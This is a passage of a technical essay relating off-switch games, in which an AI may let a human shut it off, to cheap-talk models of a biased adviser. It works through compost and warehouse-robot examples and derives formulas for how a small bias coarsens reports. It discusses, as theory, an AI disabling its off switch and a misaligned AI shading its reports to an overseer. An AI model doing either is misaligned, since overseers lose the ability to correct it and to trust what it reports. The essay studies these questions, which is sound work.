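# Off-switch games with shared payoffs as the zero-bias limit of biased cheap talk

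## Off-switch games, cheap talk and what a continuous limit would mean

An off-switch game is a mathematical model of whether an AI system will let a person switch it off. Cheap talk is communication through messages that don't themselves affect anyone's payoffs, cannot be checked and bind no one. The two subjects developed separately, in AI safety research and the economics of information. The best-known result about off-switch games is that an AI that shares its human's payoffs has good reason to leave the decision to her. The best-known result about cheap talk is that an expert whose goals differ even slightly from the listener's generally cannot report exactly what the expert knows and be believed. An AI that knows more than its overseer is in the expert's position, and few people expect its goals to match hers perfectly. So it matters whether the shared-payoff results hold approximately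 when the goals nearly match, or only when they match exactly.

### The off-switch game

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) set up a game between a human and a robot. The robot has one available action, worth U to the human, where U is positive if the action helps her and negative if it harms her. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot moves first. It can bypass the human and act at once, for example by disabling the off switch, or switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or announce the action and wait. If it waits, the human either allows the action, for a payoff of U, or presses the switch, for a payoff of 0. Both players receive the same payoff in every outcome, which game theorists call a common payoff.

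A rational human lets the action through when U is positive and blocks it when U is negative. Waiting therefore yields max(U, 0), and on average

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0),

because max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0, whatever U turns out to be. On the left is the value of waiting. On the right is the value of the better of the two options that leave the human out. So waiting is never worse, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks that U might be positive and might be negative.

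Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 with probability 0.2. Acting at once is worth 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8 because the human blocks the bad case. The margin of 4 is the expected harm she prevents (20 × 0.2). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that, in general, the margin is the smaller of the expected harm that the human blocks and the expected benefit that she lets through. They liken the result to the theorem that free information never has negative value, since the robot learns the sign of U from her decision before anything irreversible happens. When the robot's belief about U is a bell curve, the margin grows with the spread and shrinks to zero as the robot becomes certain.

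This result depends on the human choosing well. If she let the action through with a fixed probability p, regardless of U, waiting would be worth p·E[U], which never beats the better of acting and switching off. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not let the toddler switch it off. The result also depends on the human knowing U. Because she both holds the information and makes the decision, neither player has to believe the other.

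### Cheap talk

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) models a sender who observes a fact, called the state, and sends a message to a receiver. The receiver cannot observe the state, but takes an action that affects both of them. The message does not directly affect either party's payoff.

Several neighbouring models look similar and give different results. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, of a graduate course at MIT, separates them by what the players can commit to. In cheap talk the receiver cannot promise in advance how to respond to each message, the sender cannot promise in advance what to report in each state, and no message carries proof. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, a benchmark that casts language models as senders, argue that this is the right model for AI advisers, because an adviser of this kind speaks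 after seeing the facts and cannot bind itself to a reporting policy that outsiders can verify. (A developer who could prove how its model reports would weaken the argument.)

In the standard version, the state and the action are both points on a line. If the state is θ, the receiver's ideal action is θ and the sender's is θ + b. The bias b is measured in the same units as the state, and b = 0 means perfect alignment. The loss from an action a is usually quadratic, (a − θ)² for the receiver and (a − θ − b)² for the sender.

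An equilibrium consists of a strategy for each player and the receiver's beliefs about the state after each message. The sender's message must be the best one for the sender, given how the receiver responds, and the receiver's action must be the best one given those beliefs. The receiver must form the beliefs by Bayes' rule from the strategy the sender actually uses. The definition does not require honesty, so a sender who is honest in equilibrium is honest because no other message would give the sender a higher payoff.

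Every cheap-talk game has a babbling equilibrium, in which messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. A sender who is ignored has no reason to choose messages carefully, and the receiver has no reason to heed careless messages. Under full revelation, the receiver learns the state exactly. This is an equilibrium if the sender never prefers the action that a false report would bring about to the action that the truth brings about. With common payoffs this always holds, since the best action for the receiver is also the best for the sender. With exactly opposed payoffs, every equilibrium gives the players the same payoffs as babbling. Thomas Schelling noticed this contrast in 1960, and Wolitzky says curiosity about the cases in between prompted Crawford and Sobel's paper.

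A household example shows what goes wrong in between. A gardener has inspected the flower beds and knows that they need 0, 1, 2 or 3 sacks of compost. The owner has not looked, thinks the four cases equally likely, and wants to buy exactly what the beds need. The gardener likes rich soil and would prefer three-quarters of a sack more than that. Suppose the owner believes every report. When the beds need nothing, an honest "none" leaves the gardener three-quarters of a sack short of the gardener's ideal, while a false "one" overshoots the ideal by only a quarter. So the gardener says "one". But the owner can do this sum too, and stops taking "one" at face value, and the exact reports are no longer an equilibrium. (The numbers are Wolitzky's, multiplied by four and put into sacks.)

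Cruder communication does survive. Suppose the gardener can say only "none" or "some", and the owner responds to "some" by buying two sacks, the average of one, two and three. If the beds need nothing, telling the truth leaves the gardener three-quarters of a sack short, but lying overshoots by one and a quarter, so the gardener tells the truth. If the beds need anything, the gardener prefers two sacks to none, so again tells the truth. With only two messages, the gardener can't exaggerate by a small enough amount to benefit. Crawford and Sobel proved that under standard assumptions equilibrium communication always takes this form, in which the sender reveals only which of several intervals contains the state.

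Counting in whole sacks can keep a gardener with a small bias honest. A gardener who wanted only a quarter of a sack extra would report exactly, because the smallest available lie overshoots by three-quarters. But if the gardener can report the need to the gram and the owner trusts the report, a gardener with any bias will add it to the report. This is why the models that matter most for small biases let the state vary continuously.

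### Where the two meet

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues remark in a footnote that the human may know some key fact that the robot doesn't, which is a reason to keep the switch even if the robot knows her preferences. It is a bigger problem for their result if the robot knows something the human doesn't. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) point out that the original game assumes the human knows everything the AI knows. They study a version in which each side sees only part of the situation, and they also let the players exchange cheap talk first. They show that if the AI can send the human everything it has observed, there is a best joint plan in which the AI always defers, meaning that it waits and lets her decide. That plan works only if the AI reports accurately and the human believes it. Common payoffs make accurate reporting safe to assume,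 but an AI with a small bias is in the gardener's position.

*A Contextual-Bandit Oversight Game with Two-Sided Informational Asymmetry* (Tong, 2026) gives an example in which beliefs alone determine the outcome. A warehouse robot proposes a fast retrieval from a high shelf, worth +430 if the rack is sound and −840 if a bracket is about to give way. The robot's sensors show that the bracket is failing, but the operator cannot see this and puts the chance of danger at 0.3. For her, the expected value of the retrieval is 0.7 × 430 − 0.3 × 840 = +49, so without further information she lets it proceed. If she takes a request for oversight to mean that the robot has found a hazard, she stops the retrieval. If she treats the request as uninformative, the robot has no reason to ask, since asking lowers the payoff by 100, and it goes ahead even though its sensors show the hazard.

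The robot shares her payoffs throughout this example, so it would gain nothing by misleading her. The request is not strictly cheap talk, because making it lowers their shared payoff. But ignoring the warning does the same damage as ignoring a message in a babbling equilibrium, even though the bias is zero. Shared payoffs therefore do not guarantee that the human will listen.

It also matters who sends the messages. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) make the human the sender. She reports her preferences to a robot, which learns from her reports and maximises her utility. As one would expect, they find that she has no incentive to lie. The problem is harder when the AI is the sender. *Friend or Foe* (2025) treats a version of this case in which an aligned and a misaligned AI can both send cheap-talk messages to a designer, who doesn't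 know which one sent a given message. Misalignment can approach zero only if it is a matter of degree, as it is with Crawford and Sobel's bias.

### Four meanings of "continuous"

A quantity is continuous at zero bias if its values at small biases approach its value at b = 0. Crawford and Sobel showed, under some further assumptions, that the receiver does better as the two players' preferences become more similar, provided that the players coordinate on the equilibrium with the most intervals. This result depends heavily on that proviso, and it doesn't establish what the receiver's payoff converges to. One can also follow at least four different things in the game as b shrinks, and some may converge to their values at b = 0 while others jump.

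The easiest test to pass is whether the receiver's payoff in her best equilibrium approaches its zero-bias value as the bias shrinks. Let V(b) be her expected payoff in that equilibrium at bias b. At b = 0 full revelation is available, so V(0) is what she would get if she could see the state herself. If V(b) approaches V(0), a small misalignment need not reduce her payoff much. The speed matters as well. At a bias of 0.01, a loss equal to b is 0.01, but a loss equal to the square root of b is 0.1.

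One can instead follow the whole set of equilibria as the bias shrinks to zero. Continuity then involves two requirements. Upper hemicontinuity requires that if a sequence of equilibria at ever smaller biases converges, its limit is an equilibrium of the perfectly aligned game. Lower hemicontinuity requires that every equilibrium of the aligned game has equilibria of slightly biased games close to it, and this is the requirement that matters for full revelation. Both requirements depend on how "close" is defined. For example, a sender who names one of a thousand tiny intervals never reports the state exactly, yet leads the receiver to nearly the same actions as one who does.

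Neither test predicts what the players will do. A prediction needs a rule that picks one equilibrium at each bias, and the third question is whether that equilibrium also converges. Garber and colleagues study optimal policy pairs, which are pairs of strategies, one for each player, that give the highest shared expected payoff. With a common payoff, such a pair is always an equilibrium, because a player who could gain by deviating would raise the shared payoff, which is already at its maximum. Studying optimal pairs is a natural way to analyse the aligned game, but it is also a selection rule, and it excludes babbling without justification. Once b is above zero, there are two payoffs to maximise, so "the best pair" no longer has a single meaning. If the players still reach an informative equilibrium, something else has to lead them to it, perhaps a convention or the way they learned to play.

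Finally, the AI's choice to defer is binary, so it can flip or stay the same while the payoffs change smoothly. In the numerical example above, waiting beat acting by a margin of 4, but a robot almost certain that its action is good has a margin close to zero, even with common payoffs. One can model a slight misalignment as an action bonus β, an extra payoff that the AI gets whenever its action goes ahead. One can then ask how large β can be before the AI stops waiting, and in how many of the situations it might meet it would still wait. The margin may also change where the human depends on the AI's reports. If bias makes those reports coarser, she decides on poorer information, and waiting for her decision is worth less to both of them.

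## How the loss shrinks with bias when the state is uniform and payoffs are quadratic

When bias makes an AI's reports coarser, an overseer who relies on them loses something, and the uniform–quadratic model lets us calculate exactly how much. The state θ is uniformly distributed on [0, 1], and both players have the quadratic losses described above. In the most informative equilibrium, the receiver's expected loss is at most b/3, and only slightly less than b/3 when b is small. The loss therefore goes to zero with the bias, so the receiver's payoff in her best equilibrium is continuous at b = 0. But it shrinks only in proportion to b, much more slowly than the b² that squared losses might suggest.

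Suppose the beds need anything from 0 to 100 kilograms of compost, with every amount equally likely, and the gardener wants one kilogram more than the owner would choose to buy. Measured with 100 kilograms as 1, the bias is 0.01.

### How long the cells must be

In a partition equilibrium with N intervals, or cells, the receiver learns only which cell contains θ, and θ is equally likely to be anywhere in that cell. With squared losses, her best action is the average of the possible states, which is the cell's midpoint. The sender in effect chooses among N midpoints and prefers the one closest to the sender's ideal action, θ + b.

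Cells of equal length can't form an equilibrium when the sender is biased. Suppose the sender reports either "lower half" or "upper half", and the receiver responds with 0.25 or 0.75. With b = 0.01, a sender who sees θ = 0.495 wants an action of 0.505. That is slightly nearer to 0.75 than to 0.25, so the sender falsely reports the upper half. To remove this incentive, the upper action has to be further from the boundary than the lower action. Each action is the midpoint of its cell, so the upper cell has to be longer.

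To find out how much longer, take a state exactly on the boundary between a cell of length ℓ and the next cell up, of length ℓ′. The lower midpoint is ℓ/2 below the boundary and the upper midpoint is ℓ′/2 above it. The sender's ideal action is b above the boundary, so the two midpoints lie at distances ℓ/2 + b and ℓ′/2 − b from the ideal. These distances must be equal. If one were smaller, the sender would strictly prefer that action at the boundary, and would still prefer it at states just across the boundary, where the equilibrium calls for the other report. Therefore

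ℓ/2 + b = ℓ′/2 − b, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4b.

Each cell is longer than the one below it by four times the bias. In the compost example, that is four kilograms per cell.

If this condition holds at every boundary, the sender never gains by lying. In states above a boundary, the sender's ideal action is higher, so the upper action is closer to it. In states below the boundary, the lower action is closer. Wolitzky points out that the same simplification works in Crawford and Sobel's general model, where one equation per boundary replaces a separate honesty condition for every state.

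### How many cells fit

If the lowest cell has length ℓ₁, the others have lengths ℓ₁ + 4b, ℓ₁ + 8b and so on. Together they must cover the whole range, so

Nℓ₁ + 4b(1 + 2 + … + (N − 1)) = Nℓ₁ + 2bN(N − 1) = 1.

The second term is the length that the increments use up. Whatever is left, the N cells share equally, and ℓ₁ is each cell's share. Since ℓ₁ has to be positive, an N-cell equilibrium exists exactly when 2bN(N − 1) is below 1. Solving for N gives

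N < ½(1 + √(1 + 2/b)),

and the largest whole number that satisfies this is, for small b, about 1/√(2b). Cutting the bias to a quarter therefore roughly doubles the number of cells. A hundred cells would require a bias of about 0.00005, which is five grams of compost in 100 kilograms.

With b = 0.01, the increments for seven cells add up to 0.04 × 21 = 0.84 of the range. Dividing the remaining 0.16 by seven gives a lowest cell of about 0.023. Seven is the maximum, because the increments for eight cells would add up to 0.04 × 28 = 1.12, which is more than the whole range. Hasani Balyani and colleagues, whose benchmark for language models includes this case, give the following lengths and actions. The last column is the cell's share of the receiver's expected loss.

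| State between | Length | Receiver's action | Share of loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0.023 | 0.023 | 0.011 | under 0.1% |
| 0.023 and 0.086 | 0.063 | 0.054 | 1% |
| 0.086 and 0.189 | 0.103 | 0.137 | 3% |
| 0.189 and 0.331 | 0.143 | 0.260 | 7% |
| 0.331 and 0.514 | 0.183 | 0.423 | 15% |
| 0.514 and 0.737 | 0.223 | 0.626 | 28% |
| 0.737 and 1 | 0.263 | 0.869 | 46% |

So a gardener who wants one extra kilogram can credibly tell the owner whether the beds need 1 kilogram or 5, but not whether they need 75 or 99. When the beds need 73.7 kilograms, which is the highest boundary, the gardener would like the owner to buy 74.7. The two nearest amounts the owner might buy are 62.6 and 86.9 kilograms. Both are about 12.1 kilograms away from 74.7, so the gardener is indifferent between them.

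The lopsidedness comes from the direction of the bias. A sender who wants higher actions is believable when reporting a low state, because doing so goes against its interest. The same sender would like the receiver to believe the state is high whether or not it is, so its reports of high states have to be vague to be credible.

### The loss formula

When the state is equally likely to be anywhere in a cell of length ℓ and the receiver picks the midpoint, her expected squared error is ℓ²/12. The state falls in that cell with probability ℓ, so her overall loss is the sum of ℓ³/12 over all the cells.

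To add up the cubes, write each length as the average length 1/N plus a deviation. The deviations are 2b times −(N − 1), −(N − 3), and so on up to N − 1. They are symmetric around zero, so they sum to zero and so do their cubes. Only their squares contribute, and these add up to 4b²N(N² − 1)/3. The result is

receiver loss = 1/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3.

The first term is what the receiver would lose if the N cells were equal in length, and the second is the extra loss because they are unequal. For b = 0.01 and N = 7, the two terms are 0.0017 and 0.0016, which add up to 0.0033. Without a message, she would choose 0.5 and lose 1/12, or about 0.083, so communication removes about 96% of the loss.

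Adding cells shrinks the first term and raises the second. As b goes to zero, N² grows like 1/(2b), so the first term is approximately 2b/12 = b/6 and the second is approximately b²/(6b) = b/6. The total loss is therefore approximately b/3, and half of it comes from having few cells and half from their unequal sizes.

Rearranging the same formula shows how good the approximation is:

receiver loss = b(1 − b)/3 + (ℓ₁ − 2b)²/12.

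In the most informative equilibrium the lowest cell is between 0 and 4b long, because a longer one would leave room for a further cell. The squared term can therefore be at most 4b²/12 = b²/3, and the loss always lies between b/3 − b²/3 and b/3. At a bias of 0.01, the lower figure is 99% of the upper one. (Coarser equilibria exist too, at every bias, all the way down to babbling, and they lose more.)

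The loss changes continuously with the bias, even though the number of cells changes in whole steps, because each new cell enters at the bottom of the range with length zero. For example, three cells become possible once b drops below 1/12. At b = 1/12 exactly, the two-cell equilibrium has cells of length 1/3 and 2/3, and the three-cell formula gives the same division with an extra cell of length 0. Both formulas give a loss of 1/36. At b = 0.08, just past the threshold, the lowest cell has grown to 0.013 and the other two have hardly changed. The slope of the loss as a function of b does change abruptly at each threshold.

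The following values come from the recursion and the loss formula. The last column counts the information in the report, in bits.

| Bias b | Cells N | Longest cell | Receiver loss | b/3 | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.740 | 0.0352 | 0.0400 | 0.83 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.653 | 0.0263 | 0.0267 | 1.01 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.490 | 0.0132 | 0.0133 | 1.53 |
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.263 | 0.0033 | 0.0033 | 2.55 |
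| 0.001 | 22 | 0.087 | 0.00033 | 0.00033 | 4.20 |

Even at b = 0.12, where the sender can convey only "low" or "high", b/3 overstates the loss by less than 14%. At b = 0.01, the error is about 1%.

### Why the loss is of order b and not b²

When the bias b is small, the receiver's equilibrium loss is about b/3, which is much larger than b². At b = 0.01, b² is 0.0001 and the equilibrium loss is 33 times as large. The ratio grows like 1/(3b) as the bias shrinks. The receiver would lose exactly b² if the sender simply added b to every report and she took the reports at face value, because her action would always be off by b. She would lose the same amount by letting the sender choose the action. Dessein (2002), in *Authority and Communication in Organizations*, found that a principal prefers delegating in this way to communication when the conflict is small relative to her uncertainty.

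In equilibrium the receiver's actions are not off by b in any consistent direction. She knows the sender's strategy and corrects for it, so her action is right on average in every cell. All of her loss comes from not knowing where in the cell the state is, and the cells are much longer than b. Each is only 4b longer than the one below, but there are about 1/√(2b) of them, so the increments pile up. The longest cell has length of about

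4b × 1/√(2b) = √(8b).

At b = 0.001 this gives a length of 0.089, close to the true length of 0.087, which is 87 times the bias. The loss scales with the square of the length, so a length of order √b gives a loss of order b.

Dilmé (2022), in *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest*, works through the cases where the bias b is exactly 1/(2N²), which give N cells with boundaries at the square numbers divided by N². When b = 0.02, there are five cells, with boundaries at 1/25, 4/25, 9/25 and 16/25. The cell lengths are 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 twenty-fifths, so each cell is 2/25 = 0.08 longer than the last, as the recursion requires.

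Dilmé also describes what happens near any given state θ when the bias is small. The squared length of the cell that contains θ is approximately 8bθ. This follows from the recursion. Moving up from a cell of length ℓ to the next one, of length ℓ + 4b, raises the squared length by about 8bℓ, and the move covers a distance of about ℓ, so the squared length grows by 8b per unit of distance. It starts near zero at the bottom of the range. The average of θ is ½, so the average squared length is 4b, and dividing by 12 gives b/3 again. (Other distributions of the state change the constant.)

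The receiver's typical error, measured as the square root of her expected loss, is about √(b/3). In the compost example, a disagreement of one kilogram leaves the owner with a typical error of 5.7 kilograms, and reducing that error to one kilogram would require a disagreement of about 30 grams. In general, reducing the typical error by a factor of ten requires reducing the sender's bias by a factor of about a hundred.

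The receiver's worst-case error also goes to zero as b does. In the most informative equilibrium, no cell is longer than √(8b), so her action is always within √(2b) of the state, which is the action she would take under full revelation. In this model, games with small enough bias therefore have equilibria arbitrarily close to the fully revealing equilibrium of the aligned game, if closeness is measured by actions rather than messages.

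### The sender's loss

The coarseness hurts the sender too. The receiver's errors average zero within each cell, so the sender's expected quadratic loss is the receiver's plus b². *Mediation, arbitration and negotiation*, a 2009 paper by Goltsman, Hörner and colleagues, traces this identity to Crawford and Sobel and shows that it also holds when the two sides communicate through a mediator. Because the difference is b² however many cells there are, the sender and the receiver rank the equilibria in the same order, as *On the Number of Bins in Equilibria for Signaling Games* (2019) points out.

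At b = 0.01, the sender loses 0.0034 in the most informative equilibrium, but would lose only b² = 0.0001 if the receiver learned the state exactly. Before seeing the state, the sender would therefore prefer to make a binding promise to report it exactly, which would benefit both players equally. Cheap talk rules out such promises, so both bear a loss that neither wants. For small b, nearly all of the sender's loss comes from the receiver not learning the exact state, and only b² comes from the disagreement over the action itself.

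### Counting the information in bits

The entropy of the report is the sum of ℓ log₂(1/ℓ) over the cells, where ℓ is a cell's length. This equals the information the report gives about the state, because the state determines which cell the sender names. At b = 0.01 there are seven cells and the report carries 2.55 bits. Seven equally likely messages would carry more, log₂ 7 = 2.81 bits, but here the longer cells come up more often.

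For small b, the cell around θ has length of about √(8bθ). Averaging log₂(1/√(8bθ)) over the states gives

bits ≈ ½ log₂(1/b) − 0.78.

The formula gives 2.54 bits at b = 0.01 and 4.20 bits at b = 0.001, so it is already accurate in the range of the table. The factor of 1/2 in front of the logarithm comes from the square root in the cell length. Cutting the bias to a quarter halves the length of a typical cell, and identifying a cell half as long takes one more bit. Between b = 0.04 and b = 0.01, the number of bits rises from 1.53 to 2.55.

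The number of cells grows slowly as the bias shrinks. A sender with a bias of one millionth can name one of 707 cells, so the report carries a little over nine bits. Revealing a continuous state exactly would take infinitely many bits, so even a sender with a tiny bias remains infinitely far from an unbiased one when measured in bits. The receiver's payoff still converges to what she would get with an unbiased sender, because the missing bits describe differences in the state too small to matter much to her.

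### Whether a better way of talking would help

For small b, better ways of communicating cannot bring the loss much below b/3. In the basic model the sender speaks only once, and the message always arrives. A more general scheme uses a mediator, a neutral party who hears the sender's report in private and recommends an action, which the receiver is free to ignore. The mediator may also randomise. Goltsman and colleagues proved that no mediated scheme can bring the receiver's loss below b(1 − b)/3, and that some scheme attains this figure whenever b is below ½. The bound also covers conversations of any finite number of rounds, since a mediator could reproduce their outcomes.

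The ordinary equilibrium's loss exceeds the bound by (ℓ₁ − 2b)²/12, the squared term in the rearranged loss formula. This excess is at most b²/3, so it vanishes much faster than the loss itself as b shrinks. It is zero when the lowest cell has length 2b, which puts the cell's midpoint at b, the sender's ideal action when θ = 0. Goltsman and colleagues show that, in general, a mediated scheme is optimal exactly when the sender gets the ideal action in the lowest state. Ordinary cheap talk meets this condition when b = 1/(2N²), the same values at which the cell boundaries are proportional to square numbers.

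At other values of the bias, a little noise can close the gap. Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, study a channel that occasionally replaces the sender's message with a random one. At b = 0.1, the best equilibrium without noise has two cells, with the boundary at 0.3, and the receiver loses 37/1200. If the channel replaces one message in 126, a three-cell equilibrium becomes possible, with boundaries at 0.04 and 0.32.

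It works because when the state is in the lowest cell, the sender picks at random from almost all the available messages. A stray message therefore nearly always looks like a report of the lowest cell. The receiver allows for this by answering such reports with 0.10 instead of the cell's midpoint, 0.02. The higher answer suits an upward-biased sender, who then has less reason to exaggerate. Blume and colleagues calculate that the finer partition would by itself cut the loss from 0.0308 to 0.0280. The lost messages and the receiver's hedging add back 0.0020, for a total of 0.0300, which equals the bound b(1 − b)/3.

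For b up to 1/8, two rounds of conversation do equally well without any noise in the channel. Goltsman and colleagues show this with an equilibrium that Krishna and Morgan had constructed earlier. The sender first says whether the state is above or below some threshold, while the two players exchange random messages that work like a jointly tossed coin. If the state is below the threshold, the sender goes on to name a cell. If it is above, the coin determines whether the sender may say anything more. The risk of being cut off after reporting "above" makes the sender less tempted to exaggerate.

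These devices reduce only the b² part of the loss. At b = 0.01, the best of them would lower the receiver's loss from 0.0033007 to 0.0033000. As long as the receiver keeps the decision and cannot commit in advance to how she will use the reports, her loss is about a third of the bias.

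## General theorems on small bias, and two cases where precise communication fails

The b/3 figure depends on a uniform state and quadratic losses, but the convergence behind it holds much more widely. Spector (2000), in *Pure communication between agents with close preferences*, proved that the most informative equilibrium converges to full revelation as the sender's and receiver's preferences converge. This requires that the players' losses be smooth near the best action, and that each player know how large the bias is and know that the other knows it. If either condition fails, precise communication can break down even though the players want almost the same action.

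### Spector's theorem

In Spector's model, as Dilmé (2018) describes it in *Skewed Information Transmission*, the sender's payoff is the receiver's payoff plus ε times a fixed function of the state and the action. As ε goes to zero, the game approaches one with a common payoff. The model otherwise follows Crawford and Sobel's general one. The state lies in an interval, each player has a single best action in each state, and both players want higher actions in higher states. Payoffs are twice differentiable in the action, which rules out a kink at the best action. *Proximate preferences and almost full revelation in the Crawford–Sobel game* (2014) proves the same convergence for Crawford and Sobel's general model.

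Smoothness helps because it keeps each cell only slightly longer than the one below it. We can build an equilibrium from the bottom of the range upwards, starting with a short cell. The sender must be indifferent at that cell's upper boundary, which determines the length of the second cell, and each later cell is determined in the same way. Near its minimum, a smooth loss is close to a parabola, which is symmetric. So in a short cell the receiver chooses almost the midpoint, and a sender at a boundary compares the two nearest actions almost entirely by their distance from the sender's ideal action. Each cell is therefore longer than the one below it by at most a constant times b, as in the uniform–quadratic model, plus a constant times the squared length of the cell.

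Suppose the first cell is about √b long. Both parts of the increase are then of order b. It takes about 1/√b cells to cross the range, so the increases add up to order √b, and even the longest cell is only some multiple of √b. The last boundary will usually miss the top of the range, but it moves continuously with the length of the first cell, so a small adjustment to that length makes the two meet. Dilmé makes an argument of this kind rigorous in the 2022 paper on small conflicts of interest, and derives the rate of convergence as well as the limit.

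### How coarse the reports are in each state

Dilmé allows the state to have any smooth density f(θ) that stays above zero, and the bias to vary with the state. The sender's ideal action is θ + b·s(θ), where b is the size of the bias and s(θ) is its shape. A constant upward bias has s = 1 everywhere. When b is small, the squared length of the cell containing θ, divided by b, is close to a function c(θ) that depends only on f and s. Dilmé calls c(θ) the coarseness of communication.

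The equation for c(θ) comes from the same indifference condition as before, with one correction. If the density rises across a cell, the upper half of the cell is likelier than the lower half, so the receiver's best action lies slightly above the midpoint. For a short cell of length ℓ, the gap is

δ = ℓ² f′(θ) / (12 f(θ)).

Now take a state on the boundary between a cell of length ℓ and the next one up, of length ℓ′. The lower action is ℓ/2 − δ below the boundary and the upper action is ℓ′/2 + δ above it. The sender is indifferent between them when

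ℓ/2 − δ + b·s = ℓ′/2 + δ − b·s, which gives ℓ′ = ℓ + 4(b·s − δ).

The receiver's upward lean offsets part of the sender's bias, because a receiver who already chooses high within each cell gives an upward-biased sender some of what that sender wants. As in the uniform case, the squared length grows by twice the increment per unit of distance, which is now 8(b·s − δ). Dividing by b gives

c′(θ) = 8s(θ) − (2/3) · (f′(θ)/f(θ)) · c(θ).

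With a uniform state and a constant upward bias, this reduces to c′ = 8, so c(θ) = 8θ, as in the earlier recursion. The receiver's loss is b/12 times the average of c(θ), which is 4, so the loss is again b/3.

For other densities, a constant upward bias gives

c(θ) = 8 ∫₀^θ f(x)^(2/3) dx / f(θ)^(2/3).

Two mirror-image densities show how much the distribution matters. Under f(θ) = 0.5 + θ, a need near the top of the range is three times as likely as one near the bottom. Under f(θ) = 1.5 − θ, a need near the bottom is three times as likely. The two densities have the same variance, so a receiver who gets no message is equally uncertain under either.

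| Density of the state | Squared length of cells near the top | Receiver loss |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 + θ (rising) | 6.0b | 0.309b |
| 1 (uniform) | 8.0b | 0.333b |
| 1.5 − θ (falling) | 12.6b | 0.345b |

The rising density gives the smaller loss, even though it puts more weight on high states, which an upward-biased sender reports coarsely. If the cells were the same as in the uniform case, the loss would be 0.389b under the rising density and 0.278b under the falling one. But the receiver's lean shortens the cells when the density rises and lengthens them when it falls, and this outweighs the effect of the extra weight on high states.

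Dilmé extends the equation to any payoffs that are three times differentiable and curve downwards at the best action. The players may then differ in how they weigh errors in each direction, as long as the difference vanishes for very small errors. Such differences enter the equation the same way as the slope of the density. They change the constant in front of b but not the rate, so for smooth payoffs the receiver's loss from a small bias is proportional to b.

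### The state that the sender can report exactly

The differential equation has many solutions, one for each starting value of c. Since c is a squared length, it can't be negative. Dilmé shows that the most informative equilibria correspond to the smallest solution that is never negative. This solution touches zero at some state, which Dilmé calls the communicable state. The cells around that state are much shorter than √b, so to this order of approximation the sender reports it exactly.

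With a constant upward bias, the communicable state is the bottom of the range, and with a constant downward bias it is the top. If the bias changes sign, the communicable state may lie in between, at a point where the two players agree, but only if the sender wants to exaggerate away from that point.

Suppose a gardener wants slightly more compost than the owner does when the beds need more than 50 kilograms, and slightly less when they need less than 50. With s(θ) = 2θ − 1 and a uniform state, the equation gives c(θ) = 8(θ − ½)². The gardener's reports are very precise when the beds need about 50 kilograms, and the receiver's loss is b/18.

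A gardener who likes moderation has the opposite bias, s(θ) = 1 − 2θ, and pulls every amount slightly towards 50 kilograms. The disagreement in each state is as large as before, but c(θ) is now 8θ(1 − θ) and the loss doubles to b/9. Communication is coarsest at 50 kilograms, where the two players agree completely. The cells have to lengthen up to that point because the gardener wants to overstate the need in low states, and shorten above it because the gardener wants to understate the need in high states.

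Swapping the sender and receiver reverses the sign of the bias, which turns one of these cases into the other. Dilmé proves that when the state is uniformly distributed and the two people can choose who reports and who decides, the better arrangement is the one in which the sender's bias rises with the state.

### When less bias makes reports coarser

Reducing the bias in only some states can make things worse. In Dilmé's example, a central banker speaks to the private sector and wants investment closer to a long-run target than the private sector would choose. Suppose the target is 0.6, s(θ) = 0.6 − θ, and the state is uniformly distributed. The differential equation then puts the communicable state at zero, and the receiver's loss is 0.0889b.

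If the banker's bias is halved in states above 0.6 and unchanged below, the loss rises to 0.0924b. In high states the banker is tempted to understate, and is deterred because cells get shorter as the state rises. When the temptation is weaker, the cells shorten more slowly. They start from the same length at 0.6, so every cell above that point is longer. If the bias is instead halved only below 0.6, the loss falls by more than half, to 0.0409b, because the cells grow less as the state rises toward 0.6.

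The loss still goes to zero in proportion to b, because multiplying the bias by the same factor in every state multiplies c(θ) by that factor everywhere. But someone who corrects a sender's goals one situation at a time can't assume that each correction improves the sender's reports.

A disagreement can also be rare instead of small. Eliaz and Frug (2022), in *Toxic Types and Infectious Communication Breakdown*, study a worker who reports an ability level to an employer. If the employer hires the worker, both want the task to match the worker's ability. The employer would prefer not to hire the least able workers, but every worker wants to be hired. Refusing to hire works like an off switch that the sender never wants the receiver to press. The least able workers won't identify themselves, so they have to share a message with somewhat abler ones. Because this lowest group is coarse, the next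 group must be coarse too, and so on through the whole range. Eliaz and Frug prove that the employer chooses among only finitely many actions, although the number grows as the unwanted workers become rarer.

They also add a second stage, in which the employer sees a signal that reveals the worker's ability with a probability above one half and is otherwise noise. The employer can then change the task or fire the worker. In their two-period example, the first-stage report separates abilities into at most two groups, no matter how rare unwanted workers are. Both sides may be better off without this monitoring.

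### Agreement on the action but not on the cost of mistakes

Spector (2002) followed the convergence theorem with *Failure of communication despite close preferences*, which describes a class of cheap-talk games where communication may fail even though preferences are very close. Dilmé (2018) gives an example of such a failure that readers can work out by hand.

Suppose a gardener and an owner agree on the ideal amount of compost to buy, whatever the beds need, but weigh mistakes differently. The owner's loss is the size of the error, whether it is an excess or a shortage. The gardener minds a shortage twice as much as an equal excess. Both losses grow linearly with the error rather than quadratically. Dilmé measures the difference between them by κ, the sender's loss from overshooting relative to undershooting, divided by the same ratio for the receiver. With the gardener as sender and the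 owner as receiver, κ = ½.

Full revelation is an equilibrium, because the gardener has no reason to mislead an owner who will buy exactly the right amount. There are also partition equilibria. In each cell the owner chooses the midpoint. At a boundary, the lower action is a shortage of ℓ/2 and the upper action is an excess of ℓ′/2, which costs the gardener only half as much per kilogram. The gardener is indifferent when

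ℓ/2 = ½ × ℓ′/2, which gives ℓ′ = 2ℓ.

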